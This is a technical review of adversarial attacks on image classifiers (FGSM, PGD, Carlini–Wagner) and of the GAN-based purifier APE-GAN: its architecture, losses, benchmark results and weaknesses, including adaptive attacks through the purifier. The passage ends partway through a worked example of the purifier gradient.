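# Generative adversarial networks for creating and removing adversarial perturbations

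## Adversarial perturbations, GANs and what the attacker knows

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and outputs a label. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make the classifier get the label wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed. Since 2017, part of that literature has used generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of networks that researchers train against each other until one produces realistic images. Some GANs, such as APE-GAN, clean an image before it reaches the classifier, while others, such as AdvGAN, produce the harmful change.

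### Measuring a perturbation

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and x′ is the adversarial example. The perturbation is δ = x′ − x. The attacker wants one particular wrong label in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong label in an untargeted one.

Whether a change counts as slight depends on human judgement. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) treat the human as a second classifier. Their definition requires that the model's label for x′ differs from its label for x, that the human's label stays the same, and that the two images lie within a fixed distance of each other. Researchers can't run a human annotator inside an optimisation loop, so in practice they limit the size of δ in some norm and assume that this keeps the picture's content unchanged. That limit is the perturbation budget, ε.

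*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. L0 is the number of pixels that change, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker changes a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white, the perturbation is (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0). Its L0 norm is 2, its L2 norm is √(0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.22, and its L∞ norm is 0.2. If the attacker instead changes all four pixels by 0.1, L0 rises to 4, while L2 falls to 0.2 and L∞ to 0.1. Which perturbation is smaller therefore depends on the norm, and an L∞ limit of 0.1 allows only the second.

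A value of ε therefore means little without its norm and pixel scale. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and 8 on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The 8 is on a scale of 0 to 255. On a scale of 0 to 1 it is about 0.03, a tenth of the MNIST budget. They also note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 on that scale can turn any image a uniform grey, so that no classifier can recognise it.

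### FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack

To find a harmful δ, an attacker can reuse the machinery that trained the network. Training computes how the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network is wrong, responds to small changes in the weights θ. The attacker holds the weights still and computes how the loss responds to small changes in the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

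x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down, and the attack spends the whole L∞ budget in one step. (Carlini and Wagner print the formula with a minus sign, because they use the targeted version, which lowers the loss for the target label.)

This crude step can work because small changes to many pixels add up. If the classifier's score for the correct class in the four-pixel example is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights 1, −2, 1.5 and −0.5, then moving each pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction lowers the score by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. In general, the drop is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with weights of the same average size, moving each pixel by 0.1 would lower the score by 98. Random noise of the same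 size has much less effect because its contributions to the sum cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made a maxout network (one with piecewise linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

Networks are only roughly linear, however, and the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

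xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection back into the budget, which for an L∞ budget means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget and, on MNIST, took 40 steps of size 0.01. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

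PGD's extra steps make it a stronger test than FGSM. When the same researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD examples, a defence known as adversarial training, it labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

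FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss up. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here t is the target class, and the values Z(x′)ᵢ are the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last layer. The L2 version squares the length of δ. The constant c sets the weight of misclassification relative to the size of the perturbation, and the attack finds a good value by binary search. The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed every other logit.

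Suppose κ = 0 and the target class starts with a logit of 3 and the correct class with a logit of 5. Then f = 2, and the optimiser changes the image to reduce f. When the two logits are equal, f reaches 0 and can fall no further. Increasing the target class's logit beyond that point doesn't lower f, but the objective still penalises the size of the perturbation, so the optimiser shrinks δ until the image is at the decision boundary, where the two classes tie. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, warns that any slight further change may therefore undo the misclassification. Even rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file slightly degrades the attack, and Carlini and Wagner included an extra search step to correct for this.

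With κ = 20, the function f keeps falling until the target logit leads by 20, which puts the image well inside the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and tested examples computed on one against the other. The share that fooled the second network rose linearly with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20, but their default was κ = 0. Examples with κ = 0 are an easy test of a purifier (a network that processes the input to remove perturbations before classification), because almost any small change to the image might have restored the correct label.

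### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks at once. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. One value function covers both:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

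The first average runs over real images x and the second over random vectors z. Training the discriminator raises V by pushing D(x) towards 1 and D(G(z)) towards 0. The generator affects only the second term, so training it lowers V by pushing D(G(z)) up. At the ideal end point, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, the discriminator outputs ½ for every image, and V = 2 log ½ ≈ −1.39.

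The generator's loss contains no training images. Goodfellow (2017) observes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the generator learns about real images only through the discriminator. The discriminator is in effect a loss function for realism that nobody has to write by hand, which is a large part of its appeal to people who want to remove perturbations from images or hide perturbations in them.

GAN training is unstable partly because every update to one network changes the loss function of the other, whereas ordinary training minimises a fixed loss function. The goal is also an equilibrium between two losses, which is harder to find than a minimum of one. In addition, the second term of V gives the generator almost no gradient when its images are worst. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.001 of being real, the slope of log(1 − D), measured against the discriminator's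 output before it becomes a probability, has size 0.001 as well. The usual remedy is to have the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a slope of 0.999 in the same situation.

The new cost is only a partial remedy. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that the updates still get worse and the optimisation becomes massively unstable. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, also reports oscillation. It says one reason discriminators overpower generators so easily is that real and generated images often occupy thin, low-dimensional regions of pixel space, in which case a perfect discriminator can exist. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, add that the two networks have to learn at a similar pace, and that even a balanced pair may suffer mode collapse,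 where the generator repeatedly outputs a few high-scoring images. Mode collapse would be particularly harmful to a defence that needs the generator to reproduce any clean image it is given.

Most methods that attack or clean images with a GAN give the generator an image instead of a random vector. The idea goes back to the image-to-image translation of Isola and colleagues in 2016, which turned satellite photographs into maps and sketches into photorealistic pictures. A purifier takes an adversarial example and outputs a cleaned image. An attack generator usually takes a clean image and outputs a perturbation, so the adversarial example is x′ = x + G(x). Once trained, the generator needs only one forward pass, while PGD needs dozens of gradient computations.

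Training a generator only to produce realistic images is no longer enough. A generator that returned the same realistic photograph for every input might fool the discriminator, but it would be useless for removing perturbations. Designers therefore add a loss term for the distance between the output and the image they want, and attackers add another that rewards misclassification. Distance alone would not be enough either, because Goodfellow shows that a network minimising mean squared error produces a blurred average when several outputs are plausible. Much of the difference between methods is in how they weight these terms.

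### What the attacker may know

The target model is the classifier under attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about this model, including its weights. FGSM, PGD and the CW attack were originally white-box attacks because they need the target model's gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights, but can query the target model and study its outputs, or compute adversarial examples on their own surrogate model and hope that they also work on the target.

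Generators allow an intermediate case between white-box and black-box attacks. A semi-whitebox attack needs the target model only while the generator trains, whereas plain FGSM needs a new gradient from the model for every image. "Grey-box" is the least consistently defined of these terms. Some papers use it for an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data but not the weights, and others for one who knows the classifier in full but nothing about the defence in front of it.

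The CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues show how much an attack's success depends on what the attacker knows. They attacked their adversarially trained network directly, then with examples from an independently trained copy, and then with examples from a copy trained only on clean images. The figures are the percentage of test images that the network still labelled correctly under each attack. Without any attack, it labelled 87.3% correctly.

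| Attack | Computed on the network itself | Computed on an independent copy | Computed on a copy trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1 | 67.0 | 85.6 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 | 64.2 | 86.0 |
| CW loss, 30 steps | 46.8 | 78.7 | not reported |

Attacks had almost no effect when the attacker's surrogate had trained on clean images. The ranking of the attacks also changed, with the CW loss doing the most damage in the white-box setting and the least when the examples came from an independent copy.

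An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from its knowledge of the classifier. In a purification defence, a purifier P processes each input before it reaches a classifier C. An oblivious attack ignores P and searches for an x′ that raises the loss of C(x′). An adaptive attack treats P and C as one system and searches for an x′ that raises the loss of C(P(x′)). In either case, the attacker may know every weight of C.

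The term "white-box" can mislead because papers define it differently. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), it means that the attacker has full access to the classifier and the defence, except for the random numbers drawn at test time. In some papers on purifiers, it means full access to the classifier only, and the reported attack is oblivious to the defence. Two papers can therefore both claim 95% accuracy against white-box attacks after running tests of very different difficulty. Even an honest attempt at the harder test can overestimate robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness to adaptive white-box attacks, and its new attacks broke six completely and one partially.

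One simple check on such claims is to compare white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does more damage, something is wrong with the white-box attack. The 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues contain a mild case of this. After they trained a network on FGSM examples, FGSM applied directly to that network caused an error rate of 17.9%, while examples made using the older, undefended network caused it to make errors 19.6% of the time.

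### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar models

Authors use "transfer" or "generalisation" for two different questions. One is whether a purifier trained on FGSM examples also cleans up PGD and CW examples for the same classifier. The other is whether an adversarial example computed on one model also fools another. Most authors reserve "transfer" for the second question.

A good answer to one question does not settle the other. Early evidence on unfamiliar attacks was discouraging. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD. They were testing adversarial training, not purification, but any defence that learns from the output of one attack runs the same risk. In a 2025 survey of the field, Chattopadhyay and colleagues still concluded that defences tend to work against particular types of attack and that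 no single defence covers them all.

Adversarial examples do transfer to models the attacker doesn't know, but how much depends on the pair of models and on the direction of transfer. In the 2014 experiments, FGSM examples made on the undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, compared with 40.9% in the reverse direction.

An oblivious attack on a purifier is a case of transfer between models, because the attacker computes the example on the classifier C alone, but it has to work on C and the purifier P together. A purifier that withstands this attack has stopped that particular transfer, but it may not withstand an example computed on C and P together.

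### Error rate, attack success rate and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. The error rate under attack is 100% minus the robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that cause the error the attacker wants. Its relation to the other two depends on what one counts.

Say a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right, and an untargeted attack on those 900 flips 720 of them. The attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. Robust accuracy is 180/1,000, or 18%, and the error rate is 82%, provided that the 100 images that were wrong from the start stay wrong. Under these conventions

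robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

An author who counts all 1,000 images will report a success rate of 82%, which includes mistakes the classifier made before the attack. This inflates the rate more when the classifier is weak. If the attack is targeted and only 450 of the 720 flipped images are assigned to the chosen class, the success rate is 50% while the error rate remains 82%. Targeted rates are more informative on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because an untargeted success there may only mean that the classifier called a German shepherd a Doberman. A purifier also alters clean images, so its evaluation should include clean accuracy with the purifier switched on.

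Robust accuracy depends on the attacks used to measure it. Carlini and Wagner explain that an attack can only put an upper bound on robustness, and that the bound may be useless if the attack is weak. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, but only 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

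## How APE-GAN removes perturbations

APE-GAN (adversarial perturbation elimination with a GAN) purifies images before they reach the classifier, which stays unchanged. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained it on FGSM examples alone, then tested it on FGSM and six other attacks. On MNIST, their classifier mislabeled 96.3% of FGSM examples without the purifier and 2.8% with it.

Researchers who make their own adversarial examples also hold the clean original of each one, so the generator can learn from pairs. One round of training has four steps:

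1. Compute an FGSM example x′ for each clean image x in a batch.
2. Pass each x′ through the generator G, which outputs a rebuilt image G(x′).
3. Train the discriminator D to give clean originals a high probability and rebuilt images a low one.
4. Train the generator to bring G(x′) closer to x, pixel by pixel, and to raise the probability that the discriminator gives it.

APE-GAN needs the discriminator only for training. Afterwards, every input, clean or adversarial, goes through the generator once and then to the classifier. (Defense-GAN, a slightly later purifier, instead runs a search for each image.) The generator's loss doesn't include the target model, which is why Shen and colleagues say that training needs no knowledge of the model's architecture or weights. Step 1 still needs gradients from some classifier, although a surrogate could supply them. The researchers trained one generator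 per dataset and put it in front of several classifiers.

In *AE-GAN*, an earlier draft of the paper, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) give a reason to expect this to work. An FGSM perturbation fools the classifier because its many small changes line up with the classifier's weights, so a purifier only has to disturb that alignment. Take the four-pixel classifier from the discussion of FGSM, with weights 1, −2, 1.5 and −0.5. The worst perturbation of 0.1 per pixel is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which lowers the score by 0.5. Suppose a purifier turns this into (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The picture is now uniformly darker and no closer to the original in any of the three norms, but the contributions to the score are −0.1, 0.2, −0.15 and 0.05, which add up to zero. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows that a purifier can defeat an attack by changing the perturbation's pattern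 without making it smaller.

### Inside the two networks

The generator starts with convolutional layers, which slide a small window of weights across the image. With a stride of 2, the window moves two pixels at a time, so each layer's output has half the width and height of its input. Deconvolutional layers then double the width and height. On MNIST, a 28 × 28 image becomes a 14 × 14 grid with 64 numbers at each position, then a 7 × 7 grid with 128. It then grows back to 14 × 14 and finally 28 × 28. A sigmoid function at the end keeps every output pixel between 0 and 1.

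The small grid in the middle of the network holds 7 × 7 × 128 = 6,272 numbers, eight times as many as the image has pixels, so it has ample room to carry a perturbation through. If the network removes a perturbation, it does so because of the training loss, not because the grid is too small to hold it. The windows are 3 × 3, so each position in the 7 × 7 grid draws on a patch of only 7 × 7 input pixels, and the generator has to distinguish genuine pixels from altered ones mostly by their neighbours.

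For CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues kept the same layers and changed only the input size and the number of colour channels. The ImageNet generator has three convolutional and three deconvolutional layers and works on 256 × 256 images. The two target models for ImageNet take 224 × 224 and 299 × 299 images, so the images also need resizing. The discriminators are ordinary convolutional classifiers that output a single probability, with three convolutional layers for the two small datasets and four for ImageNet.

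### The generator's loss

For a single image, the generator minimises

loss = 0.7 · MSE(x, G(x′)) + 0.3 · (1 − log D(G(x′)))

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the rebuilt image and the original. Shen and colleagues took this term from work on super-resolution, where a network sharpens a low-resolution picture. The other term, the adversarial loss, falls as the discriminator's output rises and is meant to keep the rebuilt images looking like clean ones.

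Suppose the rebuilt MNIST image differs from the original by at most 0.3 in every pixel, as it would if the generator returned the FGSM example unchanged. The squared error is then at most 0.09, so the pixel term is at most 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. If the discriminator outputs 0.5, the adversarial term is 0.3 × (1 + 0.693) = 0.508, and the total is at most 0.571. If it outputs 0.1, the adversarial term is 0.3 × (1 + 2.303) = 0.991, and the total is at most 1.054.

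The adversarial term is much larger than the other term, even though its weight is 0.3 and the other's is 0.7. Raising the discriminator's output from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.483, more than seven times as much as removing the entire perturbation could. (The 1 in the formula is a constant and has no effect on the generator's training.) However, a larger loss term doesn't necessarily have a larger gradient, so these figures don't prove that the discriminator contributed most to the generator's training. An experiment without the discriminator would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

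The equations for the discriminator contradict each other. The minimax objective in the paper is

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] − E[log D(G(x′))]

and the discriminator loss, which training minimises, is

−Σ [ log D(x) + log D(G(x′)) ]

The objective is better satisfied when the discriminator gives rebuilt images a low probability, but the printed loss is lower when it gives them a high one. A good discriminator might output 0.99 for an original and 0.01 for a rebuilt image, which gives a printed loss of 0.01 + 4.61 = 4.62. A useless discriminator that outputs 0.99 for both has a printed loss of only 0.02. Minimising the printed loss would therefore produce a discriminator that gives every image a high probability, and the generator would learn almost nothing from it.

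With the standard GAN loss, which has log(1 − D(G(x′))) in place of log D(G(x′)), the two figures are swapped. The most likely explanation is a misprint. The paper's equations had other errors, and in the *AE-GAN* draft the mean squared error was missing its square. Shen and colleagues released their code, and anyone who rebuilds APE-GAN should check the loss there before copying the equation.

The draft also penalised total variation, the amount by which neighbouring pixels in the rebuilt image differ, but the later version dropped this term. A lone white pixel on a black background incurs a large penalty, which matters for the attacks that APE-GAN handled worst.

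### Training settings

All the training examples came from FGSM, at one strength per dataset.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget ε (pixels from 0 to 1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8/255 ≈ 0.03 |
| Clean images | full training set | full training set | random sample of 50,000 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 | 16 |

The CIFAR-10 perturbations are fairly coarse, with a budget about three times the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used on the same dataset. Training is short, since two passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images take fewer than 1,900 batches of 64.

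Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice for every update of the discriminator to keep the discriminator's loss from dropping to zero. The discriminator tends to learn faster because telling rebuilt images from clean ones is easier than rebuilding them. This difference in learning speed makes GANs in general hard to train.

### Results on seven attacks

Four of the attacks are new to this report or appear in new versions. L-BFGS, named after the optimiser it uses, looks for a small L2 perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. DeepFool also keeps the L2 norm small. It treats the classifier as locally linear and moves the input towards the nearest decision boundary until the input crosses it. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) scores each pixel by its effect on the classification, changes the most influential one and repeats until the label changes. It therefore alters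 few pixels. The CW attack has three versions, one for each norm.

The figures below are error rates in per cent, first for the classifier alone and then with APE-GAN in front of it.

| Attack | Norm it limits | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | L2 | 93.4 → 2.2 | 92.7 → 19.9 | 93.3 → 42.9 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 96.3 → 2.8 | 77.8 → 26.4 | 72.9 → 40.1 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 97.1 → 2.2 | 98.3 → 19.2 | 98.4 → 45.9 |
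| JSMA | L0 | 97.8 → 38.6 | 94.1 → 38.3 | 98.7 → 45.0 |
| CW-L0 | L0 | 100 → 27.0 | 100 → 46.9 | 100 → 29.4 |
| CW-L2 | L2 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 30.5 | 99.7 → 26.1 |
| CW-L∞ | L∞ | 100 → 1.2 | 100 → 32.2 | 100 → 27.0 |

On MNIST, the generator worked as well against four attacks it was not trained on as it did against FGSM, or slightly better. It left far more errors under the two attacks that limit how many pixels are changed.

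The CIFAR-10 column is harder to interpret because it mixes results from three classifiers. The classifier used for the CW attacks already mislabelled 20.2% of clean images, compared with 9.9% for the one used for FGSM and JSMA and 7.1% for the one used for L-BFGS and DeepFool. Subtracting each classifier's clean error gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, the attacks that spread their changes widely add between 10 and 17 percentage points of error, and the two sparse attacks add 27 and 28. CW-L2 adds the least of the seven, even though its error in the table is higher than FGSM's.

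ImageNet doesn't fit this pattern. The same subtraction leaves 3 to 7 points for all three CW attacks, including the sparse CW-L0, and 17 to 22 for the other four. Resizing may have helped against CW-L0, since shrinking a picture from 299 to 256 pixels across blends an isolated pixel with its neighbours. But the JSMA images were resized too, and their error rate was still 45.0%, so resizing can't be the whole explanation.

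### Why sparse changes survive

FGSM moves a pixel by at most ε, which is 0.3 in the MNIST training data. A pixel that is fully white in an adversarial example therefore had an original value of at least 0.7, and a fully black one had a value of at most 0.3. A generator that learns this well will leave bright pixels bright. JSMA can turn a black pixel white, which never happened in training, and the generator will preserve that change because of what it learned from FGSM.

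On MNIST, the generator removes FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.3, whose L2 norm can reach 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. It doesn't remove the smaller perturbation made by flipping 20 pixels from black to white, which has an L2 norm of √20 ≈ 4.5. Overall size therefore doesn't determine whether the generator can remove a perturbation.

Shen and colleagues didn't test what caused these errors, but later experiments fit this account. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) retrained APE-GAN on PGD examples and tested it on MNIST with a different classifier. JSMA still caused an error rate of 36.5%, close to the original 38.6%, while the dense attacks at the standard budget caused between 2% and 12%. When they replaced half of the training attacks with DDN, which searches for small L2 perturbations, the JSMA error rate was 38.0%. Training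 on a stronger dense attack, or on two kinds of dense attack, didn't teach the generator to handle sparse ones.

The same experiments included a classifier trained on images with a small square covered up, which is a large change to a few pixels. It had the opposite weakness, with an error rate of 19.8% under JSMA and 65.2% under untargeted PGD. This is fairly good evidence that the shape of the training perturbations matters, though this defence retrained the classifier instead of purifying its inputs. On CIFAR-10 the contrast disappeared for APE-GAN because the retrained purifier also handled PGD badly, with error rates of 39.1% under JSMA and 44.4% under untargeted PGD.

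Training on FGSM may not be the only cause. MagNet, another purifier from 2017, replaces the GAN with auto-encoders, networks that learn to reproduce ordinary images. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows that images computed to fool an undefended classifier can also get past MagNet. The attack, EAD, penalises the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), which tends to concentrate the perturbation in fewer pixels. The CW attack failed in the same setting. Purifiers that rebuild an image from its own pixels may therefore have trouble with sparse changes, whatever they were trained on.

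The total-variation term from the draft might have helped here. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes total variation minimisation as a way to remove small localised changes. But with only FGSM examples in training, the generator would still not have been trained to recognise those changes. Shen and colleagues also don't compare versions with and without the term.

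### Stronger perturbations

A purifier trained at one value of ε may fail at another. Shen and colleagues tested FGSM at four strengths on the two small datasets and repeated the tests with a classifier adversarially trained on FGSM. The figures are error rates in per cent.

| Dataset and ε | Classifier alone | With APE-GAN | With adversarial training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 35.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
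| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.0 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 59.8 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 77.8 | 26.4 | 12.2 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | 84.7 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 36.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 86.3 | 55.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4 | 87.2 | 63.4 | 81.7 | 63.2 |

The MNIST generator was trained at a perturbation strength of 0.3 and works well at every strength up to that level. At 0.4 its error rate jumps from 2.8% to 21.0%. The CIFAR-10 generator was trained at 0.1, so all the other CIFAR-10 rows use stronger perturbations than its training did, and the error rate climbs to 63.4%. Some of this error isn't due to the purifier. The *AE-GAN* draft acknowledges that heavy perturbations essentially destroy an image, so that even people can't recognise it, and a change of 0.4 in every pixel of a small photograph is heavy.

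On ImageNet, doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the error rate with the purifier only from 40.1% to 42.4%. This small increase is weak evidence of better generalisation, because the attack was only slightly stronger at the larger ε. Without the purifier, the error rate rose from 72.9% to 74.8%.

Generalisation in the other direction, from weak training examples to strong attacks, is much worse. Most of the dense attacks in the original tests stop soon after the label flips, whereas FGSM uses its full budget on every image, so a generator trained on FGSM has been trained on the harder case. Zhou and colleagues did the reverse on CIFAR-10, training APE-GAN on CW-L2 examples. The error rate was 11.8% under DDN, which also looks for small L2 perturbations, and 78.1% under untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the error rates were 11.9% and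 93.2%.

### The cost on clean images

In the original tests, APE-GAN slightly raised the error rate on clean images, from 0.8% to 1.2% on MNIST, from 9.9% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.9% to 24.0% on ImageNet. When Shen and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to clean images, APE-GAN slightly lowered the error rate on all three datasets, for example from 11.3% to 10.7% on CIFAR-10.

APE-GAN's small effect on clean accuracy is a little surprising, because the generator receives only FGSM examples, not clean images, as input during training. The effect probably also depends on which attack produced the training examples. In the experiments of *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, putting a PGD-trained APE-GAN in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier raised the clean error rate from 7.7% to 23.1%. The version that Zhou and colleagues trained on CW-L2,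 which PGD defeated, had a clean error rate of 8.2%. The two experiments used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests a trade-off, since a generator that learns to undo large changes may also alter clean images more.

### Combining APE-GAN with adversarial training

A purifier does not change the classifier, so in principle it can be combined with any defence that does. Against sparse attacks on MNIST, combining APE-GAN with adversarial training worked clearly better than either defence alone. Shen and colleagues measured a JSMA error rate of 38.6% with APE-GAN, 33.6% with adversarial training and 21.0% with both. For CW-L0, the error rates were 27.0%, 15.5% and 9.5%, respectively.

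Combining APE-GAN with adversarial training can increase the error rate, even though the two defences act on different parts of the system. Under FGSM with ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier had an error rate of 12.2% by itself and 23.7% when APE-GAN processed its inputs first. The classifier had learned to classify FGSM examples directly, but the generator gave it rebuilt images with some of the detail missing.

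The paper's strongest claim for combining APE-GAN with adversarial training concerns a two-step, iterative version of FGSM. On MNIST with a step size of 0.3, the adversarially trained classifier mislabelled 84.7% of the examples on its own and 4.5% with APE-GAN in front. On CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.1, the error rates were 72.6% and 26.5%. The classifier predictably failed on its own, since Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large FGSM perturbations had no robustness to PGD. But the comparison omits APE-GAN with an ordinary classifier. That simpler system did almost as well as the combination under single-step FGSM, so APE-GAN may be responsible for most of the combination's performance here too.

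### What the attacks left out

Shen and colleagues call their tests white-box, but the term applies only to the classifier. They computed every adversarial example on the classifier alone, without the purifier, so the results show only that a purifier trained on FGSM examples generalises across several attacks that don't account for it.

Some of these attacks were also fragile. The CW examples used κ = 0, the setting that makes them easiest to undo. Shen and colleagues warn against saving their adversarial examples as ordinary picture files, because rounding each pixel to one of 256 levels seriously degrades them. Rounding changes a pixel by at most 0.002. A generator that rebuilds the whole image changes it far more, so it could break such an example without having learned much about adversarial perturbations.

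A detail in the paper's appendix shows how weak some of the tests were. Shen and colleagues took CIFAR-10 examples made against two of their classifiers and gave them to the third, a DenseNet with a clean error rate of 9.9%. Its error rate was 10.7% on the L-BFGS examples, 12.5% on the DeepFool examples and 11.8% on the CW examples. With APE-GAN protecting the original classifiers, the corresponding error rates were 19.9%, 19.2% and at least 30.5%. Someone who expected these attacks would have done better to swap the classifier than to clean the images. (The comparison is a little unfair for CW, since the classifier under that attack was poor to begin with.)

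FGSM examples are more robust than CW-L2 examples. In the *AE-GAN* draft's tests, around 60% of the FGSM examples made on each of three surrogate networks fooled a fourth network. The drop from 77.8% to 26.4% under FGSM on CIFAR-10 is therefore better evidence of cleaning than the drop from 100% to 30.5% under CW-L2, even though the CW-L2 drop is larger. But FGSM is also the only attack the generator trained on.

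An adaptive attacker can compute gradients through the generator as easily as through the classifier, because both are ordinary neural networks. Carlini and Wagner (2017) did so successfully within months, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

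## Attacking APE-GAN and its classifier as one network

When Shen and colleagues published APE-GAN, they invited new attacks on it. Carlini and Wagner obliged in November 2017, more or less by accident. They were studying MagNet, noticed that APE-GAN was very similar and tested it too. They needed no new technique, because a purifier G followed by a classifier is simply a deeper neural network and the CW attack works on it as usual. The only change is in the misclassification term, which uses the logits of the purified image, Z(G(x′)), in place of Z(x′):

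minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max{Z(G(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(G(x′))ₜ , 0 )

The first term still measures the distance between the adversarial example and the original, because those are the images a person would compare. The formula does not limit how much the purified image can change.

### The gradient through the purifier

To lower this loss, the attacker needs to know how each input pixel affects the logits after purification. If u = G(x′) is the purified image and ℓ is the misclassification term, the chain rule gives

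∇ₓ′ ℓ = J(x′)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ ℓ

The factor ∇ᵤ ℓ is the gradient that an attack on the classifier alone would use, evaluated at the purified image. J is the generator's Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. Any software that can train the generator can also compute this product.

An oblivious attack leaves J out. In the four-pixel classifier with weights 1, −2, 1.5 and −0.5, the worst perturbation of 0.1 per pixel was (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which lowered the score by 0.5. Suppose a purifier replaces the first two pixels with their mean and does the same for the last two. The perturbation averages to zero within each pair, so the purifier removes it completely, and the defence would look perfect if this were the only attack tested.

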